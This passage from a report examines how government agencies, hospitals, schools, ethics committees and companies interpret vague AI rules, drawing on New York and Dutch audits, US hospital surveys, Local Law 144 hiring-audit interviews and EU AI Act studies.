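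The office had evidence that the device helped, since its satisfaction surveys showed a 95% reduction in loneliness among users in 2023. But a satisfaction survey is a poor way to find wrong answers. A user who got bad medication advice in a friendly voice might believe it and still report being satisfied. The auditors also learned that the developers owned the recorded data, and that officials did not know whether the vendor could use it to build other products.

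Corrections' contract protected data better. The department owned the recordings of prisoners' calls, and the vendor could not use or share them without its consent. But the contract did not address bias. The software compares voices to catch a prisoner who uses someone else's personal identification number, and a false match could lead to an unnecessary investigation. Kim told CBS6 that staff checked the software's matches. But the department did not record how often the software was wrong, so it could not tell whether errors fell more heavily on one group.

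A simple tally could have shown this. Suppose the software flags 200 calls from each of two groups of prisoners, and staff find that 10 flags in the first group and 40 in the second are mistakes. The error rates are 5% and 20%, a gap worth raising with the vendor. Staff who clear the 50 mistakes one at a time, without recording them, may never notice it. Corrections could reasonably say that a human oversaw each match, while the auditors could reasonably say that nobody oversaw the system. A policy that requires only "human oversight" leaves unclear whether reviewing each match is enough.

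At Transportation, the vendor told the auditors that its product used AI for other clients, but not in the version it had set up for the department. The auditors did not have enough information to decide whether that was right, and recommended that the department discuss it with ITS. Even a perfect definition of AI would not have settled the question, because the department could not establish what its software did.

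All four agencies had trained staff to use their AI systems, but none had trained them on the risk of inaccuracy or bias. None kept a formal inventory of AI systems. The auditors blamed much of this on the state policy, which had only two sentences on managing bias and referred agencies to federal guidelines for detail. ITS officials said they learned of an AI system when an agency tried to buy one or asked for support. An agency that did not recognise its own software as AI could therefore use it without ITS knowing.

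### What the agencies reported afterwards

ITS revised the policy in March 2025, shortly before the Comptroller published the audit. According to an opinion article from the Comptroller's side in Finger Lakes Daily News, the new version requires agencies to assess risks, check performance and assign a person to oversee any system that makes a decision affecting the public. Agencies still lacked specific procedures for testing accuracy and fairness, according to the same article.

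The state's first public inventory followed on 30 December 2025. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported tools that could directly affect the public, for a total of 19 tools. The Office for the Aging listed its companion device. Motor Vehicles listed a tool for verifying documents and one for translating forms, but not facial recognition, and did not answer Zou's questions. The omission is consistent with Motor Vehicles having kept to its reading, but does not prove it, because agencies can ask ITS to withhold a tool from the public list for privacy or safety reasons.

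Zou also found a case that fits divergent interpretation better than anything in the audit. The State Police and the state's homeland security agency both use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring product, but only the homeland security agency's use appeared in the inventory. The State Police said it used the product for notifications, not criminal investigations. The two agencies may have interpreted the same policy differently, but they may also have used the product differently, or ITS may have withheld the State Police entry.

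ITS revised the policy again in June 2026. Zou reports that the revision dropped a requirement for some agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess AI risks together with ITS. This left more of the interpretation to the agencies, although the auditors had found that they lacked enough help. ITS director Dru Rai had described the division of work to legislators in February: "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk."

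### When the enforcer cannot read the law either

An office that enforces a vague rule also has to interpret it. The Comptroller's December 2025 audit examined how DCWP enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. It found at least 17 potential problems in the 32 published bias audits in which DCWP had found one problem.

The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All of them had published an audit, so the sample left out employers with no audit on their websites, who made up 373 of the 391 that the Cornell students searched. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Some companies may have had more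 than one potential violation, so fewer than 17 companies may have had problems.

Judging whether an auditor was independent, or whether the data suited the test, takes more skill than checking whether a web page contains a summary. DCWP acknowledged that it had limited technical capability and had an arrangement to get help from the city's technology office. But *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that it did not consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. DCWP therefore often went without expert advice on this question, which employers also answer for themselves.

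DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency received only two about automated hiring tools during the audit period. The auditors tested this process by calling 311, the city's public hotline, with complaints of their own. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The city's system also failed to record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

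If real complaints got through at the same rate as the test calls, the two that DCWP received would imply about

2 ÷ 0.25 = 8

attempts. Two complaints are too few for a precise estimate, but even 40 attempts in two years would be very few for a city with millions of workers, so misrouting probably explains only part of the silence. Job applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using, and the Cornell students had found candidate notices at only 13 of the 391 employers.

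DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first argument is weak because any such evidence would have had to come from a complaint line that lost most of the test calls or from reviews that missed most of the potential problems. For the same reason, the city's low enforcement numbers from these years do not show that employers were complying.

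The argument about resources is stronger. DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* show that its labour office had 13 investigators at the end of 2025 and opened 477 investigations that year, or about 37 per investigator. The figures don't separate out Local Law 144, which another unit may handle, so they only indicate how stretched the department was. They also don't explain why reviewers didn't use the department's enforcement workbook, which would have given them a ready-made procedure.

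DCWP accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff on complaints, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renewed their annual audits and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might review some. Its policy may have changed since Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in 2026. The law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement.

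The weak reviews could also have affected how employers understood the law. The caterers in Yapp and Fairman's study learned what food law required from the jobs their inspector listed. An employer who relied on DCWP in the same way would have learned that almost any published audit was good enough. In Lipsky's terms, the reviewers' routine would then have become the law in practice. There is no direct evidence that employers drew this lesson, and many probably never heard from the department at all.

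### Audits of the Dutch and US governments

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers a much larger group of public bodies in less detail. The 70 government organisations that took part reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments, and Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) puts the number in regular use at 120. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems.

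Only 5% of the systems, about 22, appeared in the national Algorithm Register. The Dutch government had introduced the register after a scandal in which officials, relying partly on algorithms, wrongly accused thousands of people of childcare benefit fraud. Many of the missing systems were experiments that an organisation might see no reason to register. But 120 systems were in regular use, and even if all 22 registered systems were among them, that would be only about 18%.

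The Court of Audit also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a high-risk label brings oversight duties that a lower label avoids. The incentive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, but it is a reason to check whether officials more often err toward low risk. If confusing rules were the only cause of misclassification, officials should rate systems too high about as often as too low, unless the rules themselves pushed them one way.

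Most of the Dutch organisations had little experience with AI, since 88% used no more than three systems. Their staff may not assess AI risks often enough to become good at it. A large police force or benefits agency can apply what it learns to many systems.

In the United States, GAO, the congressional audit office, has paid more attention to the instructions agencies receive. Its *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) counted 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance. Agency compliance staff therefore have to understand far more than OMB's memorandum on high-impact AI.

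For GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), auditors asked a panel of experts about the privacy risks and challenges of government AI, then compared OMB's guidance with ten of the challenges. The guidance gave direction on two, building a more skilled workforce and expanding AI use with privacy protections in place, as HSToday's *GAO* explains. It did not fully address the other eight, and it did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider when writing their policies. In this case the auditors traced the problem to the guidance itself, so an agency with a thin privacy policy may have followed it faithfully.

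GAO wants OMB to fill the gaps. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues would probably worry about the timing, because they expect a detailed checklist written too early to encourage box-ticking. A list of known privacy risks seems fairly safe, though, because it would give agencies risks to consider without setting fixed requirements.

The workload has also grown quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported AI uses across 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Better reporting may account for some of the increase. But unless an agency's review staff also nearly doubled, they probably had less time for each system, and Lipsky's theory predicts that staff with less time will take shortcuts.

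Agencies do not always choose the AI they have to review. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) found that vendors sometimes introduced AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific requirement for AI. If an agency hasn't written down what it needs the AI to do, its reviewers have no agreed purpose to test it against. They may have to ask the vendor, as New York's Department of Transportation did.

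### How far the audits can be trusted

Four agencies out of about a hundred are too few to show how common their problems are, and the 32 companies in the Local Law 144 audit had all at least published something. The Dutch figures cover more organisations, but they depend on what officials reported about their own systems. An official who did not think of a program as AI, as happened at Motor Vehicles, might have left it out of the 433 systems.

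The auditors also had to interpret vague rules. The state's definition strongly supports their interpretation of facial recognition. The 17 potential violations they found of Local Law 144 are less certain, especially since DCWP declined to investigate them fully. A specialist in bias testing might clear some of the 17 or find others that the auditors missed.

Comptroller DiNapoli also had an interest in the results, because he was proposing a bill to require regular independent audits of state agencies' AI. This matters mainly for general judgements, such as the conclusion that the state's guidance was "inadequate", since anyone with a contract can check a finding that it lacks a clause.

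Auditors can most easily check whether documents and structures exist, and they tend to recommend more of them. The Comptroller told agencies to create AI policies and governance structures. Motor Vehicles already had both and still exempted facial recognition. The other three agencies could follow the advice and end up in the same position, unless their new committees also had to decide which existing systems the policy covered and have ITS check those decisions.

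None of these audits measured harm. The Comptroller's findings do not identify any driver whom facial recognition wrongly linked to fraud or any prisoner whom the voice software wrongly exposed to an investigation. Such cases may exist, but Corrections kept no error figures. The auditors could have tested the voice software on recordings of known speakers, much as they tested the city's hotline by calling it. Without such a test, the quality of an agency's paperwork does not show whether its tool is accurate.

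## What surveys of hospitals, schools and companies show

Surveys cover enough institutions to show whether those with more money and staff carry out a duty better, which audits of a few agencies cannot show. But the institutions describe themselves, and nobody checks the work they report.

### Bias testing before the hospital rule

The largest of these surveys is an annual questionnaire on information technology from the American Hospital Association, a trade body. The association sends it to hospital chief executives and asks them to have the person who knows most about the hospital's systems fill it in. In 2023 it first asked about predictive models, which estimate, for example, which patients will develop sepsis or miss an appointment. That year's survey ran from March to August, and 58% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US answered.

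*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyses survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models, according to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). Among the users, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias, so about 29% of all the hospitals both used models and tested them for bias.

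Hospitals were more likely to report testing their models for both accuracy and bias if they had high operating margins, belonged to multi-hospital systems or built some of their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues thought the link with building models was probably due to expertise, since developing a model and checking one take much the same skills. About a quarter of the hospitals used only models from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

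These answers predate the May 2025 deadline for making "reasonable efforts" against discrimination by clinical tools, so they are a baseline and cannot measure compliance. The survey questions also don't match the duty closely, because the rule prescribes no tests. A hospital that dropped race from a kidney formula without running any tests might be closer to what the rule asks than one that tested all its software but never listed its paper scoring charts, yet it would look worse in the survey.

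### What had moved by 2024

In September 2025, the federal health technology office published *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). It compares hospitals' 2023 survey answers with those from April to September 2024, when the response rate was 51%. The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% to 71%.

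Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated for bias using data from "your hospital or health system", choosing from all, most, some, few, none or don't know. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share answering "all" or "most" rose from 44% to 57%, but the share that had evaluated at least a few models barely changed, from 73% to 74%. So hospitals that already did some testing reported doing more of it, and hardly any additional hospitals started.

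This breakdown also corrects a widely reported figure. Nong and colleagues, as quoted by MedTech Dive, wrote that 56% of hospitals using models "did not report evaluating their deployed models for bias". But the remaining 44% matches the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models, and another 29% had tested some or a few. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* uses the looser count, which puts bias evaluation at 74% in 2024, and calls it positive that most hospitals already evaluate their tools. Both counts come from the same questionnaire, so the choice between them largely determines how diligent hospitals appear.

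In 2024, 21% of respondents answered "don't know" about bias testing. If Chang and colleagues included these answers in the total, as their figures suggest, only about 5% of hospitals said they had tested no models for bias. A "don't know" from a chief information officer could mean that nobody tests, or that a clinical committee tests without telling the IT department. In the same survey, 66% of hospitals said a dedicated committee was accountable for evaluating models, and only 41% named IT staff.

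The table shows how many hospitals using predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for bias.

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 57% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| Uses the leading records vendor (Epic) | 45% | 64% |
| Uses another records vendor | 42% | 45% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
| Non-profit | 38% | 55% |
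| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |
| 400 beds or more | 45% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 41% | 52% |

The gap in predictive AI use between system members and independent hospitals roughly doubled in a year, from 16 percentage points to 31. Only about 170 of the independent hospitals that answered in 2024 used predictive AI, so their true rate could easily have risen by a few points, but it is unlikely to have risen as much as the rate among system members.

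The mix of hospitals that answered differed between the two years, which could explain some of the change. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed the same surveys separately and found nearly the same rise, from 45% to 56.9%. They also found that hospitals that did not respond tended to be smaller, rural and independent. Both teams gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that seldom answered, but weighting can't correct for small hospitals not answering because they have no testing to report. A comparison of only the 1,493 hospitals in Huang and colleagues' data that answered in both years would be more convincing.

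The same study found that the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. This was probably due in part to a change in who filled in the form or how they understood it. If so, the reported rise in testing may be partly due to the same change.

HHS issued its rule on clinical tools at about the time the 2024 survey began, so a few hospitals may have been preparing for it. The next survey ran from April to October 2025, across the deadline. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some AI by then, but it covers adoption and suppliers, not testing. In its 2026 questionnaire, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks separately about testing predictive models and testing generative AI. It also asks hospitals for what share of their tools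 they have information such as training data and test results. The answers should help show how many hospitals could test properly.

### What a hospital means by "yes"

The questionnaire gives one example of a bias check, "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors". A false positive is a patient the model wrongly flags, and parity means this happens equally often in each group. A hospital could run this check and still miss a serious problem.

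Suppose a sepsis alert screens two groups of patients, each with 1,000 people who don't have sepsis and 100 who do. It wrongly flags 100 people in each group, a false positive rate of 10%, so it passes a bias test that compares only false positives. But it catches 80 of the sepsis cases in the first group and only 50 in the second. Staff who ran only that test would report that they had tested for bias, and so would staff who had found the missed cases and changed the threshold.

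The question also does not cover how often a hospital tests, which groups it compares or what it does with a bad result. A hospital that checked average scores for men and women once, two years ago, can tick "all models", and so can one that recalculates error rates by race and age every quarter and has dropped two products as a result.

Before the survey data were available, Nong interviewed people at 13 academic medical centres, which are among the best-resourced hospitals in the country. Practice ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every tool using machine learning to one person who basically decided what to use. Only four of the 13 described any consideration of equity in their process, Nong told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2025). Hospitals that knew researchers and regulators were worried about biased algorithms also had a reason to overstate their testing, and Nong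 and colleagues acknowledged that some may have done so.

Small hospitals also have too few patients from some groups to test a model's fairness reliably, a problem that more or better-trained staff wouldn't solve. If a rural hospital's model scored 40 patients from a minority group who did not have the condition and wrongly flagged four, the measured false positive rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. The hospital couldn't tell whether the model treats the group fairly. A hospital in a large system can pool its records with its sister hospitals. The survey accepts testing on data from the "health system", so such a hospital can also answer yes based on a test its headquarters ran.

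### Why wealth is weak evidence of capacity

Interpretive capacity may explain the difference between rich and poor hospitals, since hospitals with money can hire data scientists to test models. But hospitals with high margins differ from others in many other ways, some of which could produce the same pattern.

Ownership may partly explain the link between hospitals' margins and bias testing. In 2023 for-profit hospitals had operating margins of 14.0%, against 4.4% for non-profits and 3.4% for government hospitals, and hospitals in systems had higher margins than average, according to the health policy organisation KFF. For-profit hospitals also reported by far the most bias testing. They reported testing for accuracy and for bias at identical rates, 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024, as one would expect if a few corporate offices had answered for many hospitals. If so, the 222 for-profit hospitals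 in the 2024 sample represent far fewer separate decisions, and the link between margins and testing may partly reflect those offices' answers.

A made-up example shows how much system membership could do by itself. Suppose 60% of system hospitals test their models and 30% of independent ones do, whatever their finances. If 80% of rich hospitals and 30% of poor ones belong to systems, the rates will be

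rich: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

poor: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%.

Rich hospitals come out 15 points ahead even though money made no difference among hospitals inside or outside systems. Researchers can adjust for system membership, but it is hard to know what the adjustment removes. Hospitals in a system may test more because they share a team of data scientists, which is capacity, or because the system's lawyers ordered them all to test, which is closer to a management decision.

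Nong and colleagues listed several reasons a hospital might not test its AI, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Cost and a lack of technical skill limit a hospital's capacity to test. A hospital might also underestimate the possible harm, have no financial incentive to test, or think nobody requires it. A poor hospital might have any of these reasons, and a grant for a data scientist would do little about the last three. The survey records only whether a hospital tested, so it can't show which reasons applied.

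The comparison may also understate the effect of capacity, because only hospitals that use predictive AI answer the question about testing. In 2024, 86% of system hospitals used it, compared with 37% of independent ones. Many of the least equipped hospitals are therefore missing from the figures, and the independent hospitals that remain are probably better equipped than most.

Hospitals that test their predictive models thoroughly may be slower to adopt generative AI than those that test only a little. If this holds up, it matters more than the testing rate. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) counted how many hospitals checked most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, for bias and for performance after launch. Generative AI was already in use in the records systems of 28% of hospitals that ran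 none of these checks, 61% of those that ran one and 40% of those that ran all three. Another 40% of the hospitals that ran all three planned to start within a year, and they might have been waiting until they could do it safely. But ownership could also account for part of the difference, because for-profit hospitals reported the most testing and were mostly planning to use generative AI but not yet using it.

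Schools show a similar gap by wealth. In spring 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, asked school principals whether their school or district had provided guidance on the use of AI by staff, teachers or students. Kaufman and colleagues reported in 2025 that 18% said yes. The share was 25% in the schools with the least poverty and 13% in those with the most. A separate RAND survey of districts that autumn found that 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, against 39% of high-poverty ones. Again, "guidance" could be a detailed policy or a paragraph in a staff email. Few districts were legally required to issue guidance at the time, so a poor district without any may have had more urgent things to do.

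### Hospitals at the May 2025 deadline

On 30 April 2025, the day before the deadline, STAT News published *Health systems in limbo as HHS stays quiet on nondiscrimination rules* (Palmer, 2025), a report on how hospitals were getting on. It is journalism, with no sample or response rate, and it quotes nobody from a small or rural hospital, but it records what people close to the problem were unsure of.

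Much of their doubt was about enforcement. HHS had removed information about Section 1557 from its websites early in the new administration and did not answer questions about its plans. Lou Hart, medical director of health equity at Yale New Haven Health, called the situation "a giant game of wait and see". Diane Hoffmann, who teaches health law at the University of Maryland, said hospital lawyers knew about the deadline but that "nobody is really doing much". About six months earlier, hospitals had started asking Aidoc, which sells AI for prioritising urgent scans, about the rule, and then the questions tailed off.

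A team at Yale New Haven found 57 tools that used race, colour or national origin, and decided whether to stop using each one, replace it or reduce its risk. A few had accepted substitutes, such as the race-free version of a common kidney calculation, and a few were so outdated that the hospital dropped them. About half had no simple fix. For those, clinicians have to handle each case individually, for instance by telling the patient that the tool uses race and discussing its limits before choosing a treatment.

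A federal investigator might or might not accept that conversation as a reasonable effort. The list of 57 also leaves out tools that use only age, sex or disability, which the rule covers too. Any such list would miss the pulse oximeter, a fingertip device that measures blood oxygen. It doesn't take race as an input, but its readings are known to be biased by skin tone.

Yale's hospital had enough staff to find and sort its tools, which was the first part of the duty. They still didn't know how much was enough or whether anyone would ask, so a staff shortage doesn't explain those doubts. A clinic without such a team would have the same doubts and no list of its tools.

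In a survey from the second quarter of 2025, 70% of health system finance chiefs said they had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% in 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. Only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools. The question covered "any type" of process, so the increase could include new committees that have not yet met. The rapid spread of AI would explain the increase at least as well as the deadline.

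### Fifteen people on the EU AI Act

There is much less evidence on companies under the EU AI Act. Requirements engineers turn customer and legal requirements into specifications that developers can build and test, so they would do much of the interpreting in a software company. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts from industry and universities, then surveyed people in requirements engineering and related jobs in early 2026.

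Seven of the 15 respondents (47%) spent less than ten hours a month, or no time at all, working out what regulations required and checking that projects met them. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 25% and 70%. Lai and colleagues recruited respondents through an open link shared on social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, so no response rate can be calculated. They say the sample leans towards organisations already interested in the Act.

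The respondents came mostly from research, consulting and IT, and ten of the 15 worked for organisations with at least 250 employees. None came from the hospitals, schools or councils that will have to use the finished systems. The question about hours covered regulations in general, including EU privacy law, so respondents may have spent even less time on the AI Act alone.

The few hours spent on the Act could reflect a shortage of staff, or sensible timing, since its duties for high-risk systems were not yet in force. One respondent said the main challenge was finding capacity for the Act while meeting daily delivery pressures, and industry interviewees said they handled it as a best-effort activity. Fourteen of the 15 respondents called the Act at least fairly important, but only one reported having fully implemented and monitored internal requirements.

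One small result in the survey also goes against the simplest version of the capacity theory. Lai and colleagues combined several answers into a readiness score from 0 to 100. The five people working on high-risk systems scored 40 and the others scored 60, although the high-risk group rated the Act as more important. Perhaps the high-risk group was further behind, or perhaps they had read enough of the Act to see how much was left to do. With a group of five, one or two different respondents could have reversed the result.

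## What interviews and field studies show about how staff interpret rules

Surveys of the time companies spend on regulation rarely distinguish between reading the law, emailing a supplier and filling in a form. Researchers have tried to find out what staff do by interviewing them or working alongside them. Their studies cover hiring audits in New York, companies preparing for the EU AI Act, British councils and Tanzanian ethics committees. Most rely on 15 to 25 people who agreed to talk, so they are better evidence of how an institution reaches an interpretation than of how many institutions share it.

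### Who decides that the law applies, and who may audit

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with Local Law 144. They included people who audited hiring tools, prepared companies for audits or advised them on the law. The interviews ran from July to December 2023, the first six months of enforcement. Employers who had decided the law did not apply to them had no reason to hire an auditor, so the interviewees could describe them only second-hand.

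Employers decide almost alone whether the law covers their software. One interviewee called the law "too open for interpretation" about which systems it covered. Another said that many auditors' first hurdle was a client who wanted to know whether an audit was a good use of resources. An employer can settle that question by concluding that its software does not "substantially assist" anyone and so falls outside the law. Groves and colleagues point out that job applicants have no formal way to challenge this conclusion.

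The wording had been in dispute before the law took effect. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rules. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, saying employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. So at least some of the vagueness that employers later relied on was there because industry groups had argued for it. The researchers blame the definition for the small number of published audits, but some of them had submitted comments on the civil society side.

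The law also requires an "independent" auditor, and the interviewees disagreed about who qualified. Some prepared a company's data before an audit, and some carried out the audit. Others advised on how to fix a biased tool, or certified that another firm had audited it properly. Two people who helped companies prepare for audits refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should never give advice. Another said working closely with clients on their data produced a better audit. Two interviewees pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors in the US from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

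Some employers had audited their own tools, reasoning that another department of the same company was independent enough. That reading is hard to defend, since the law rules out auditors with a financial stake in the employer. But employers do not have to send their audits to the city, so a company could post the result without explaining its reasoning to anyone.

### Data that a supplier holds

To calculate impact ratios, an auditor needs the tool's scores and the candidates' sex, race and ethnicity. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the data. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the figures. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors made it harder to get the data.

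The city's guidance gave little direction on which records to use. According to the same auditor, anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results". Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs. For the sales job it passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. For the warehouse job it passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. An audit of both jobs gives

men: 110 ÷ 200 = 55%

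women: 80 ÷ 200 = 40%

impact ratio: 40 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.73.

An audit of the sales job alone gives a ratio of 1. Both auditors would have done the arithmetic correctly.

Some clients had no demographic data. The city's rules prohibit auditors from inferring it, but interviewees said that some still guessed race or sex from candidates' names. One client with no record of gender assumed that half the candidates were women, because about half the US population is. If an auditor applied that assumption to both the applicants and the people the tool selected, the ratio would be 1 however biased the tool was. Other clients had never collected data on ethnicity or gender and believed that this made bias impossible.

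Companies also rely on their suppliers' word in areas other than hiring. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers already used AI in their core business. Ten spoke of having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance, and ten saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility. Only five mentioned confusion about what the AI Act would mean for them, but the others didn't necessarily understand it. The researchers recruited people from their own networks, in jobs ranging from marketing to cybersecurity, and some may never have had to read the Act.

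### When the text runs out

Research ethics committees in Tanzania must decide whether health studies may go ahead, under national guidelines that contain little about AI. Their duty to review research is older and broader than any AI rule, but they face the same problem as a hospital with an open-ended mandate. For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 25 people from ten of the country's 17 registered committees between October 2023 and June 2024. Fifteen were committee members and ten ran the committees' offices.

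Committees have to decide on every application, and one member said that when the national policies did not cover an issue, "we have to improvise". The head of one office described adapting general procedures to AI studies, which slowed the reviews. Committees also ask outside experts, but applications pile up when the experts are unavailable.

Staff review only what they know how to judge. Another office head said that staff could make sure the forms were complete but couldn't judge whether an algorithm was fair. A committee reviewing a hypothetical study of software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays could check the consent form and ask where the researchers will store the images. It probably couldn't tell whether the software misses more cases among patients with HIV because its developers trained it mostly on people without HIV. The committee could therefore approve a complete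 application without examining the study's most serious risk.

These committees don't seem to lack general experience, as ten of the 15 members had served for more than five years, but only one was an information technologist. One member also said that a lack of funds left some applications unreviewed for two or three months. Haule and colleagues suggest that relying on discretion may make decisions inconsistent. This is plausible, but they did not compare how different committees decided the same application.

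British council staff also have general principles and few specifics, but unlike a committee reviewing an application, they can proceed without asking anyone. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar bodies between June and August 2025. The national government has set out five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision). The principles have no statutory force, so a council that interprets them loosely breaks no AI law, though it must still follow data protection law.

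Councils turned these principles into quite different local rules. In a 2025 consultation by the Local Government Association, which represents councils, 3% of responding councils had banned generative AI on council devices, while the rest allowed it, some with limits and some without. Interview participants attributed some of this variation to capacity. They regarded the data protection impact assessment, a formal review of the risks to people's personal data, as one of their main safeguards, but councils differed widely in their ability to carry one out. One participant said that best practice was "only for councils with a certain amount of capacity".

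Lyu and colleagues examined services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. The law requires councils to treat each child's needs individually. AI can draft a child's plan quickly, and the quality doesn't drop when staff are tired. But participants reported that parents feared the plans would all look the same. A council therefore has to decide how much a caseworker must change a draft before the plan is specific to that child, and neither the principles nor any sector guidance covers this.

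Staff did much of the interpreting themselves. They taught themselves to use the tools or copied colleagues, and some pasted sensitive information about children into public chatbots. One participant described their council's AI policy as long-winded, full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Another doubted that a policy changed how people used the tools. As Lipsky's work on frontline staff would predict, the habits they copied had in effect become the council's policy.

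Participants also argued that caution among managers made matters worse, because staff used unsafe tools when managers delayed approving safe ones. A strict official interpretation of the rules could therefore lead to looser practice, and an outsider who compared only the written policies could misjudge which councils were stricter in practice. The study doesn't compare councils that approved tools quickly with those that approved them slowly, so this is the participants' explanation. One of its strongest proponents, who warned that the biggest risk was "not doing it", had also designed an AI drafting tool.

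### Requirements that developers took up, and requirements they resented

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tracked how a software team handled EU AI Act requirements, rather than relying on interviews, in which people describe their work from memory. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the company they studied, a startup with about ten people in development and related jobs that makes training and support software for industrial sites. Its products did not count as high-risk, so most of the requirements were not binding on it, but its managers wanted to prepare.

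Jarvers first reduced the relevant articles of the Act to 14 requirements and checked with the company's chief technology officer that they suited its work. In November 2025, eight colleagues, seven of them engineers or developers, spent 90 minutes working through them. In small groups, they wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and what else it could do. Then they placed all 14 on a chart of impact against effort. The company turned the results into ordinary tasks in its project software. The researchers tracked progress for eight weeks and found three patterns.

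In the first, the developers already wanted what the Act required. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that someone can later trace what went wrong. The developers wanted these records because customers' error reports were often incomplete. They installed one logging tool for both purposes.

In the second, the team concluded that it already complied. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The team checked its product and decided that the feature names, icons and opening messages already told them, so it only had to write this down.

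In the third, the developers felt the requirement was disconnected from their work, and compliance risked becoming symbolic. The Act requires detailed technical documentation, whose value beyond compliance they rated as "negligible". They expected that keeping it up to date would take a lot of effort and mainly serve auditors. The team already looked for risks when it tested and debugged code, and it saw the formal risk management process as a rigid extra.

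Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos attribute the difference to who benefits. Developers valued requirements that helped users or themselves and had little enthusiasm for ones that helped outsiders check their work. This complicates the idea that vague wording causes box-ticking. The documentation duty is among the more specific of the 14 requirements, with an annex listing what to include, yet it was one of those the team liked least. Uncertainty did matter elsewhere. The team built on other companies' models rather than training its own, so it struggled to see how the Act's data rules applied to it. It was also unsure whether to write full documentation or wait for a simplified template promised to small companies under the Act.

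The developers gave these ratings before they had written much of the documentation, so the ratings reflect their opinions at that stage and don't show that it turned out badly. The second pattern is also open to doubt, because a team that wants to believe it already complies will often conclude that it does. New York's Department of Motor Vehicles was just as confident that its facial recognition was not AI. The startup had worked from the legal text with some past advice from legal scholars, but no regulator checked its conclusion. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that such workshops don't guarantee a correct reading.

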